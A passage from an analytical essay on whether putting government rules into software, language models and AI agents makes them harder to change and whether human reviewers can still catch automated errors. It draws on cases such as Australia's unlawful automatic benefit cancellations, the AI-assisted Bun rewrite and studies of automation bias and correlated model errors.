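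Schneier and Sanders think AI is well suited to finding obsolete or duplicated provisions, which people in Ireland have done without a partisan purpose. But they point out that supporters of the American plans, including those in Ohio and Virginia, openly want less regulation. An AI tool following their instructions would not be a neutral way to identify which rules had failed.

The law also makes repealing rules slower than selecting them for repeal. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for repealing a rule, much as it must for adopting one. The agency must usually also invite and consider public comments. Software can write 100,000 explanations quickly, but officials would have to check that each was true and be ready to defend it in court.

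Schneier and Sanders saw few successful examples of automation at DOGE by September 2025. Two months later, the head of the federal personnel office said that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body. Far fewer than half of federal rules had been repealed by then, and any further repeals depended on individual agencies. The slow procedures that frustrate Pahlka had made it hard to abolish rules in bulk. These procedures protect useful rules as well as harmful ones, so removing them would make government easier to correct but would also make it easier to abolish rules that worked.

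### States that are too strong or too weak

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that keeping AI out of government would also be dangerous. It borrows the term "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong enough to restrain each other. A state that is too powerful becomes a "despotic Leviathan", and one that is too weak to keep order or protect rights is an "absent Leviathan". The paper defines AGI as AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. Bullock and colleagues think it could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

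A government that adopted such AI could watch its citizens far more closely and concentrate decisions in very few hands. If a government didn't adopt it, companies and criminals might use AI to build financial arrangements too complex for officials to follow, and billions of AI agents acting for their users might generate more activity than regulators could examine. That government would find it harder to correct its rules because it would understand less about their effects.

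Closer monitoring could make laws harder or easier to correct. Many traffic laws work tolerably because the police don't enforce them every time. American drivers regularly roll through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal, and Tesla's driving software learned the habit from them. In 2022 the federal road safety agency had the company recall the software. Bullock and colleagues warn that enforcing every rule perfectly could "calcify" the law, since officials would no longer adapt it to circumstances. But they also think perfect enforcement would expose laws that had been bearable only because officials were lenient, and create pressure to reform them.

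Whether reform follows probably depends on who is harmed. If cameras fined every driver who rolled through an empty junction, drivers would complain to legislators within days. The IRS system for checking claims for a tax credit for low earners has had a less visible effect. It selects these claims because their simple returns suit its written rules, and the resulting audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues argue that more capable AI could take more account of circumstances and could also examine the complicated returns of the rich. That would be an improvement, but IRS leaders would have to want to audit the rich more often. The corridor is a metaphor, and nobody has measured its width, so it can't settle how much AI is too much.

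### Wanting to correct and being able to

Schneier and Sanders emphasise the aims of the people in charge. AI could translate public services for people who don't speak English, or shorten the queue for disability claims by doing preliminary document reviews, but it could also help an administration dismantle services it dislikes. Software that finds unusually strict judges can also find unusually generous ones, and a government that wanted to pay fewer benefits could pressure the generous ones. Schneier and Sanders therefore want leaders who act in the public interest, open disclosure of how agencies use AI, and independent inspectors with legal backing. They note that the administration behind DOGE had dismissed inspectors general, the officials who do this work.

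Knowing about a problem doesn't guarantee that an office will act. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation in which a model flagged firms as fraudulent and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department stood to gain money by acting, but it responded slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up the model's warnings. An office that learned it had wrongly refused thousands of families would have to pay them, so it would have less reason to hurry. Families might use AI to write better appeals, but someone in the office would still have to change the rule.

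An agency also needs staff who can tell when its tools are wrong. Engstrom and Ho (2019) warn in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* that badly managed AI can erode the expertise inside public offices. Bell adds that senior officials may find the data specialists who run a model even harder to supervise than the caseworkers it replaced. The SSA reduced this danger by leaving every disability decision on the merits to its staff. If another agency bought similar software and dismissed most of the people who wrote its decisions, it would still receive the alerts, but few of the remaining staff could tell which alerts were right.

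## Does putting rules into software make them harder to change?

Officials who know a rule is wrong and have the authority to change it may still have to change the software that applies it. The first premise of the argument for entrenchment is that changing the software becomes more expensive over time. The idea comes from economics, where Brian Arthur used it to explain how an inferior technology can drive out a better one.

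### Increasing returns

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, analysed two technologies, A and B, that each improve as more people adopt them. Users arrive one at a time and take whichever is worth more to them at that moment. In a simple version, half the users prefer A by an amount *d*, the other half prefer B by the same amount, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds *r* to its value. A user who prefers B will still take A if

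*r × (adopters of A − adopters of B) > d*

or in other words if A's lead is greater than *d/r*. When *d* is 10 and *r* is 2, that is a lead of five. At exactly five she is indifferent. At six she takes A, which increases its lead, so the next person who prefers B has even more reason to do the same. From then on everybody takes A.

As *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains, Arthur proved that if returns are increasing, one technology eventually wins in this way, and the order in which users happen to arrive affects which one. Until then, the lead goes up or down by one at random with each arrival, and with these numbers it takes an average of 36 arrivals for one of them to get six ahead. The winner may be the worse technology, because the loser might have improved more with the same users. If *r* were zero, everyone would keep choosing their favourite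 regardless of which technology was ahead.

Railway gauges are a standard example of path dependence, because a gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the lines it connects with use it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*. Economists disagree about how often such processes lead to bad outcomes. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence against the QWERTY keyboard, the best-known supposed case, was poor, and that someone can usually make money by organising a switch to a better product. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that this remedy is much weaker in politics, because no competitor takes customers from a badly run ministry, politicians seldom wait for benefits that will arrive after the next election, and many political institutions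 are designed to be hard to change.

Arthur's users choose separately, whereas the head of a public agency can order everyone to switch at once. But a similar calculation applies to the agency's costs. Let *d* be what a better rule is worth to the agency and *r* the cost of adapting each thing that depends on the old one. With the same numbers, the change is worth making only if fewer than five things depend on the old rule. A housing office might have added such things because each was useful, including another agency's database that reads the office's income figures, clerks who have learned its screens, a supplier's contract, and a rule that gives free school meals to any family on housing benefit.

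Whether a change is worth its cost also depends on whose gains are counted. Wrongful refusals hurt families, but that harm doesn't appear in the office's budget, so the office may find a change too expensive even when it would be well worth the money to the public.

### Old systems and their suppliers

Governments keep software for a long time. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office identified the ten federal systems most in need of replacement. They were between 8 and 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. Its 2025 list had eleven systems, eight of which used outdated programming languages. In Britain, the National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that departments had at least 228 outdated, or "legacy", systems, about half of them without a fully funded plan to deal with their problems. A government review published the same month estimated that legacy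 systems made up 28 per cent of central government's systems in 2024, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. An earlier official estimate put the cost of maintaining old systems in 2019 at £2.3 billion, almost half of central government's IT spending.

Software can be hard to replace without its rules being hard to change. The core of the IRS's system for individual taxpayer records dates from the 1960s, and the agency has spent decades trying to replace it. Yet its programmers update the rules every year because Congress keeps changing the tax law and the filing season has a fixed date. An agency can change old code regularly if it has a deadline and keeps staff who know how.

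Many American states rely on a contractor for that knowledge. KFF Health News reported in 2024 that 25 states had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run the systems that determine eligibility for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, and that errors in these systems could take years and millions of dollars to fix. In Tennessee, families who had lost their coverage sued in 2020, and in August 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had unlawfully denied or ended coverage for thousands of people, partly because of programming errors. Litigation took up much of that time, so the case doesn't show how much faster a state with its own programmers would have fixed the errors. But a state that must buy each change from the firm that built the system has little bargaining power over the price, and an error that harms only a few families may never become a priority.

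### When the law changed and the software didn't

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows what can happen when a legislature changes a rule and the software stays the same. The framework penalises unemployed people on income support who miss compulsory tasks such as job searches and appointments. They get demerits for missed tasks, and those with enough demerits enter a "penalty zone". In that zone, a person loses one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, the person's payment is cancelled, and they have to wait four weeks and reapply. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and another agency, Services Australia, makes and cancels the payments.

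Until April 2022, the law said that if an official found no reasonable excuse for a failure, the payment "must" be reduced or cancelled. The official recorded the failure and the software imposed the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate for that person, who might, for example, have missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon. Nobody changed the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the software kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a third failure, without the official considering whether cancellation was appropriate. The agencies unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people this way between April 2022 and July 2024.

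The department itself had instructed the drafters. Its policy staff believed the amendment only described existing practice better, and assumed its lawyers understood how the automated process worked. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant, and told the Ombudsman's investigators that they had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to discuss it. After a meeting, DEWR repeated that it did not intend to change any processes. The investigators found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

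The agencies' routine checks were unlikely to find the mistake. DEWR tested whether the software followed the department's business rules, but those rules still reflected the old law. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions the law didn't support, but its staff assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem only in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024, and stopped the cancellations on 4 July without announcing it. Even then, the system wrongly cancelled another 45 people's payments automatically under a related provision. The Ombudsman did not blame DEWR for hesitating in September, when the legal position was unclear, but thought it should have acted soon after receiving the draft, since waiting left people on benefits to bear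 the risk of a mistake.

Other faults in the same software suggest that it was hard to repair. In April 2020 DEWR's IT staff found that the software was keeping some people in the penalty zone too long, and in June 2021 they found a second error with the same effect. The two errors affected 1,165 people, but the department did not release fixes until August and September 2023. In February 2024 it discovered that the fixes had caused a third error, which led to 99 wrongful penalties for 73 people. A 2025 review by Deloitte concluded that the system had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the law. Deloitte had used a language model to prepare the review, and had to issue a corrected version because the first contained invented references. It offered a refund of $98,000, according to The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and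 secrecy*. DEWR said that the corrections did not affect the recommendations, and the Ombudsman's legal findings rest on a separate investigation.

The department accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations in August 2025, but the repairs are still going on. A second investigation by the Ombudsman, published in December, found that the agencies' efforts to put things right for the people affected were unfair, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds employment provider oversight ineffective and remediation unfair*. The government announced money for compensation the same month. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, said he expected cancellations under the 2022 wording to resume only in the first quarter of 2027, once safeguards ensured that a person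 exercises the discretion. He told a Senate committee that restoring these powers lawfully was more complex, Shepparton News reported. DEWR restarted two other parts of the framework on 26 October 2026 and began inviting people to claim compensation that month.

Welfare groups, including Economic Justice Australia, opposed the restart. In the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), Economic Justice Australia estimates that the government illegally cancelled payments to roughly 310,000 people. The Ombudsman's figure of 964 covers only one provision of the law.

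The case supports the first premise less than it seems to. The software went unchanged in 2022 because nobody in charge realised that it had to change, not because anyone decided that changing it would cost too much. Without software, officials might well have made the same mistake, since their department would have told them to carry on as before. But the software made the mistake harder to notice, because it stopped the payment as soon as an official recorded the failure. An official who had to sign each cancellation, under a law that used the word "may", would at least have had an occasion to ask what the word meant.

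The repairs better support the idea that software makes rules harder to change. Stopping the cancellations took one decision, but making them lawful will have taken at least two and a half years. Putting one new word into effect means adding a pause between recording a failure and stopping the payment, giving officials guidance and training on what to consider, and testing whatever else depends on that step. The delay also has a good side, because the department has chosen to leave the penalty unused rather than restart it on faulty software. A faulty system that paid people would be harder to switch off, since they would lose their income while they waited for the repair.

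### Rewriting software with AI

Language models may be making some of this work much cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using an Anthropic model to translate the 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into another programming language. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, and at least two copies checked the code that another wrote. The translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year of full-time work, so he would never have attempted it that way. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, but he published detailed records of the work.

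Willison (2026) quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly aren't. In the earlier calculation, AI reduces *r*, the effort of adapting each dependent system. If *r* fell from 2 to 0.2, an agency would still benefit from a rule change worth 10 to it with almost fifty systems depending on the old rule, rather than almost five.

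But Sumner wanted the new program to behave like the old one, and he could check whether it did. Bun already had tests with more than a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on the one he was replacing. Even so, the new version introduced 19 known errors, since fixed, most of them in code that looked the same in both languages but worked differently. An agency changing a rule, however, wants the program to behave differently, and somebody has to decide exactly how. A perfect translation of the Australian software would have passed all the old tests and continued to cancel payments unlawfully.

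Part of *r* is therefore the cost of checking that the change is right, and AI may reduce that cost much less than the cost of rewriting. Suppose that rewriting accounts for 1.5 of the original 2 and checking for 0.5. If AI makes rewriting ten times cheaper but doesn't affect checking, *r* falls to 0.65, and the agency can afford to change a rule with about fifteen dependent systems, three times as many as before but far fewer than fifty. At the California unemployment agency Pahlka worked with, nobody understood how the parts of the system fitted together. In an office like that, checking may cost more than rewriting even before AI is used.

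AI might also help with checking. A language model could read old code and describe in plain words what it does, so that lawyers could compare the description with the statute. In 2021, a plain statement that the system cancels the payment as soon as an official records a third failure could have helped DEWR's lawyers. They would still have had to ask for it, and someone would have had to confirm that it was accurate.

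An agency that relies on AI to maintain its software also becomes dependent on access to a model. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that, some time after the Bun translation, US export controls made the model Sumner had used temporarily unavailable. Another model might have done the job, but a foreign government that had dismissed its programmers could not safely count on that.

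### Changing a rule, a model and an agent

The three kinds of software differ in how hard they are to change and how hard it is to check the result. Suppose a legislature decides that a housing office must stop counting rent from a lodger as family income.

If the office uses written rules, a programmer finds the condition that adds up income, removes the rent, and looks for other rules that use the same total. This can be slow in a large old system. Checking the change is fairly straightforward because the program will treat every similar family the same way, so the office can test it on a few cases. It can work out the right answer by hand for a family with a lodger, a family without one, and families just above and below the income limit.

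A learned model has no line of code about lodgers to delete. Its makers fitted it to old files in which officials had counted the rent, and no files exist yet from after the change. Experienced officials could decide a few thousand old cases again under the new law, and the office could refit the model to those decisions. But refitting may also alter decisions about families without lodgers, so the office has to compare the old and new versions on a broad sample of cases. It may be cheaper to calculate income with a written rule and use the model only for tasks that don't depend on income.

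An AI agent can be the easiest system to change, because someone can add a sentence to its instructions in a minute. Checking that the agent follows the new instruction takes longer. It may overlook the instruction when a file is long, or apply it wrongly, for example to a grown-up son who pays towards the bills. If an agent makes no mistakes on *n* independent test cases, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate is below about *3/n*. After 300 cases without a mistake, the error rate could still be almost 1 per cent, or nearly 1,000 wrong decisions a year in an office that handles 100,000 claims.

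An agent might also have coped better with the Australian amendment, because it can read about a person's circumstances and weigh them, which a fixed condition can't. But it might not be allowed to. The Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes guidance that agencies should avoid automating a discretion until they have independent legal advice, because the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise it.

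For AI agents, the first premise, that putting rules into software makes them harder to change, may be false in its simplest form, because changing an agent's instructions takes almost no effort. An office could still be reluctant to change them if every change required weeks of testing. It might also skip the testing, which would keep the rules easy to change, but then nobody would know what rules the agents actually followed.

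### Expiry dates, contracts and published code

One remedy is to make automated rules lapse unless someone renews them. American states have tried something similar with whole agencies. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law, which set agencies to close after a fixed period unless the legislature voted to keep them. About three dozen states had followed by the early 1980s. The reviews took a lot of work and seldom closed an important agency, and several states later suspended or repealed their laws. Renewal easily becomes a formality when legislators would not seriously consider closing the agency.

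An expiry date on one automated power is a more realistic threat, because the agency can do without that power for a while. Australia's experience suggests it could help. The 2022 amendments also required DEWR's secretary to draw up a Digital Protections Framework, with safeguards on matters such as fairness, privacy and freedom from bias, but set no deadline. The department drafted one, then put it off to wait for wider government work on automated decisions, and in late 2026 it was still considering comments on a draft. If the power to cancel payments automatically had been due to expire after a year without the framework, the department would have had a strong reason to finish it. An expiry date is safer for a power to penalise people than for the software that pays them, because people keep their payments if the power lapses but would go hungry if the software did.

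Contracts can give an agency the right to take its software elsewhere. US federal rules already require states to own software that they develop with federal money for programmes such as Medicaid, but states have still depended on Deloitte for changes. Owning code is of limited use to an agency that employs nobody who can alter it, though AI may make ownership more valuable by making it easier for a new supplier to take over. The Bun case suggests that an agency should also insist on owning tests that work with any supplier's software. Sumner had such tests, and most agencies probably lack them. For a benefits office, they would be thousands of example families with the correct decision for each, which lawyers would update whenever the law changed. Nobody has yet shown that owning such tests makes benefit systems cheaper to change.

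Governments can also publish their rules as code that outsiders can run, an approach known as "rules as code". There is some evidence that writing law as code exposes mistakes. French researchers who designed Catala, a programming language for legislation, worked with lawyers to translate the rules on family benefits line by line, and reported in 2021 that they had found an error in the official software. The approach works best for calculations. No formula can express what an official should consider when the law says she "may" cancel a payment, although published code would at least reveal whether the software cancels payments without her decision.

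Someone would still have to compare the code with the law. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had decided not to change the description of the process in the country's official social security guide, and the mismatch went undetected for about 17 months after the law changed. The department and Services Australia have since agreed on a protocol for what each must do, and whom it must consult, when Parliament is about to change the law.

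## Can officials still catch the system's errors?

The second premise of the argument for entrenchment is that officials who sign off on a system's decisions catch fewer wrong ones than they did when they handled the cases themselves. An official required to sign each Australian cancellation, for example, might have signed forty in a morning without thinking carefully about any of them.

### Why approving is easier than rejecting

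Officials often have to redo a system's work to check it. In a 2025 evaluation of its language model for summarising asylum interviews, the British Home Office found that the tool saved caseworkers about 23 minutes per case, but that about 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. To find out what a summary omits, a caseworker must read the transcript, which takes up much of the time saved. The law may require caseworkers to read it anyway. EIN, a British immigration law service, reports a legal opinion that they must consider all the relevant evidence, including the applicant's testimony. According to the opinion, the Home Office may also have a duty to investigate how such tools affect the quality of decisions before it deploys them.

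The design of a form can add to the pressure on officials to accept a system's recommendations. Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The documents show that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Computer Weekly reported that in August 2025 the group complained to the data protection regulator about such "design nudges".

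The Home Office told the regulator, the ICO, that staff are free to accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for doing either. It also said that IPIC applies business rules and is not a trained model. But an official with a backlog has a reason to choose the quicker option even without a target, whether the recommendation comes from a written rule or a language model. Asking officials to explain rejections is useful because it can show the people who maintain the system what is wrong with it. The Home Office could keep this benefit by asking for a short reason for acceptances as well as rejections. Neither side reports how many wrong recommendations officials accepted, so the dispute shows how a form can discourage rejection but not how much harm that does.

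Blame matters too. As Niu pointed out, an official can share it with the system only if she followed the advice. Suppose she thinks that a recommendation is wrong with probability *p*. Let *A* be the blame she expects for approving a wrong recommendation, *R* the blame for rejecting a right one, and *k* the trouble of writing the rejection. If she thinks only of herself, she will reject when

*p × A > (1 − p) × R + k*

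If an official expects equal blame for a mistaken approval and a mistaken rejection, and rejecting takes no trouble, she rejects any decision she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If she expects four times as much blame for a mistaken rejection, she has to be more than 80 per cent sure that the decision is wrong before she rejects it. These numbers are invented, and many officials also care about the families affected. But the calculation shows how an official could approve a decision she thinks is probably wrong without being careless or deceived.

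### What people do with advice

Besides automation bias, review can fail through selective adherence, in which people follow advice only when it fits what they already believe. An official with this habit may override the software often and still miss the errors that match her prejudices.

In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow algorithms more readily than human experts, and whether they follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants made a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, gave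 the same result, but participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no measurements of the same officials from before the scandal. The lack of automation bias also doesn't rule out excessive deference to software. The experiments compared trust in software with trust in an expert, so officials who deferred too readily to both would have shown no bias towards the software.

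In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 professionals in banks and personnel departments in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. A third decided alone. The others had advice from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told those with advice which kind of model they had, but these participants followed both kinds about equally often. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice.

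The generic model still influenced participants. Those who decided alone favoured women, whereas those who received its advice favoured men. Participants' previously stated preferences also affected their choices about as much with a model as without one. So they rejected much of the advice without removing the discrimination in it. The participants were not public officials, and only a few euros depended on each choice, but they did the kind of work for which European law relies on human oversight.

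The best recent evidence on language models and public benefits comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food stamps but do not decide the claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers fixed in advance how many suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21.

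| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even poor suggestions helped on average, but on the questions the control group found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds. Caseworkers who would probably have been right on their own changed their minds or didn't think the question through. They also ignored a lot of good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right, compared with 22 per cent in the control group. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall the "AI underreliance plateau".

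The caseworkers followed wrong advice too often and right advice too seldom, presumably because they couldn't tell which was which. Telling them to be more suspicious might lead them to reject more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice. The researchers had asked them not to use search engines or other tools. In a real office they could have looked up some of the answers if they had time, but offices are often short of time. According to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot else to think about.

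Training may not be enough for people to catch an AI system's errors. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a course on AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These physicians scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice had no such errors.

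These results support the second premise for errors that officials would have avoided on their own. They don't show that review makes decisions worse overall, and on the food stamp questions it made them better.

### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

Many governments have accepted automated decisions on the condition that humans review them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software. Others stress that officials may depart from its advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", without defining the term. Green argues that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that people mostly cannot. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct about three times as often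 as they were. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants, and their overrides tended to increase detention and racial disparities.

Explaining a system's output to its reviewers may not help them catch its errors. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Some guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the software too often. That is a poor test, because a reviewer should nearly always agree with a very accurate system, and could pass the test by overriding good decisions.

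His more serious charge is that these policies protect bad systems. A legislature that worries about a faulty model may allow it once somebody promises that an official will make the final decision. Courts have reasoned this way too. Wisconsin's supreme court accepted COMPAS scores in Loomis's case partly because judges could decide how much weight to give them. If something then goes wrong, the agency's leaders and the supplier can blame the official for missing it, even though they chose the system and set her workload.

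Green's own evidence includes a notable exception. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a score that predicts the risk to the child. For a time, a fault made the tool miscalculate some scores, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff overrode many of them. The staff also had the details of the report and could look up the family's records, which may explain why they did better than people who had only a score to judge. This suggests that an agency weakens review when it uses software to gather the facts as well as to recommend a decision.

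Green's case against the policies therefore holds despite the exception, because it requires only that a legislature can't assume reviewers will catch enough errors. He would require an agency to justify its system in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of review works, and to obtain public approval before using it. Such justifications could end up like Pahlka's security checklists, but the agency would at least have to measure how well its reviewers perform.

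The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on human oversight. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Better together*, the main purpose of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under another article, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

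Article 14 doesn't say what share of errors a reviewer must catch. While the law was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued that regulators should require tests of whether oversight works. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment with banking and personnel staff that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 gave agencies more time to prepare by postponing the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, which include decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own safety rules.

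### When review gets worse and results get better

A falling catch rate is not always bad for the people who depend on an office. In an invented example, a housing office decides 1,000 cases a year, its software gets 5 per cent of them wrong, and reviewers catch 40 per cent of the errors. The number that get through is

*1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.40) = 30*

The office then buys a better system that gets only 1 per cent wrong. Reviewers relax and catch only 20 per cent of the errors, so

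*1,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.20) = 8*

Review is now half as effective, but the office makes 22 fewer wrong decisions. Even without any review, only ten errors would get through. Automation bias alone therefore does not prove that automation harms the public, since wrong decisions can fall even as review gets worse.

But the comparison treats errors as interchangeable. If the 30 original errors had unrelated causes and could happen to anyone, a family had a 3 per cent chance of a wrong decision each year and would rarely get two in a row. Now suppose that the eight remaining errors all come from the new system misreading shared leases, and that only ten families have such leases. Eight of those ten families get a wrong decision one year and another the next, so the office has become almost unusable for them even though the average error rate has fallen.

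Reviewers are also badly placed to notice this. They caught two of the ten errors, perhaps on different desks and months apart, and each reviewer may have thought she was fixing an isolated slip. Such case correction leaves the misreading of shared leases in place. To find it, someone has to compare the reversed decisions to see what they have in common. An office can therefore judge its review process properly only if it knows how often reviewers catch different kinds of error and errors affecting different groups of people.

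### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers can recognise an error only if they know what a good decision looks like. The best recent measurement of whether people lose that knowledge comes from medicine. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres where doctors began using AI during colonoscopies to help them find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

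That is a large drop in a short time. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and differences between patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the drop. Three months also seems too short for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. She may instead have got used to looking where the screen directed her, in which case practice might restore her performance fairly quickly.

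Officials' ability to reason about a case may fade more than their practised routines. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, but had more trouble keeping track of their position and deciding what to do next. Deciding a housing claim is closer to these reasoning tasks. No comparable study seems to have measured benefits caseworkers' skills before and after automation, so any estimate of how fast they lose them is a guess.

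An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers faces a harder problem than one whose staff are out of practice. Indiana is a partly encouraging example. In 2006 the state hired IBM under a ten-year contract to modernise and run much of its welfare eligibility system. About 1,500 state employees moved to a contractor, and call centres and document processing replaced much of individual caseworkers' work. After complaints about lost documents and wrongful refusals, the governor cancelled the contract in 2009, and the state went back to having more caseworkers deal with people in local offices.

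Indiana could do this after three years partly because many of the people who knew the work were still doing similar work nearby. The state also kept much of the new technology, so it never returned to fully manual work. An agency trying this after ten years without caseworkers would have to recruit and train new ones, with few people left to teach them. It would probably have to keep the faulty system running in the meantime. Agencies can guard against this more cheaply by having staff decide a small share of cases by hand from the start. Similarly, the American aviation regulator has encouraged airlines since 2013 to give pilots chances to fly manually.

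### Using AI to review AI

If people are slow or inattentive reviewers, an agency might have another AI system review decisions instead. A language model can read every page of a file, and it checks the last case of the day as closely as the first. The Social Security Administration's Insight program does something similar for decisions that people write. When software also writes the decisions, the value of the review depends largely on whether the two systems make the same mistakes.

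To continue the invented example, suppose an AI reviewer looks at the 30 errors that the first system's human reviewers missed and catches 70 per cent of them, leaving nine. If 20 of the 30 come from a clause that both models misread, however, the reviewer approves those 20 and catches seven of the other ten, leaving 23. The office might also feel safer than before, because two systems had agreed on each of the 20 wrong decisions.

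Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The overlap was especially high among the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A reviewing model bought from a second supplier is therefore less independent than one might hope.

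AI reviewers may also apply different standards from the agency's. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested how language models rank people who need help with homelessness. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with official scoring systems, or sometimes a negative one, and didn't match experienced caseworkers' judgement. Official scores can be wrong too, and newer or specially adapted models might do better. But a reviewer that disagrees with the official rules for no clear reason would overwhelm staff with false alarms.

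A second system is most useful when it works in a different way or has different information. If a language model has worked out a family's income from its documents, a simple program can recalculate the total and compare it with tax records. The program doesn't read documents such as leases, so it avoids the errors a language model can make in reading them. The office can send officials the cases where the two systems disagree, which gives them a specific question to investigate. Officials would still have to examine some cases where the systems agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

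### Review designs with some evidence

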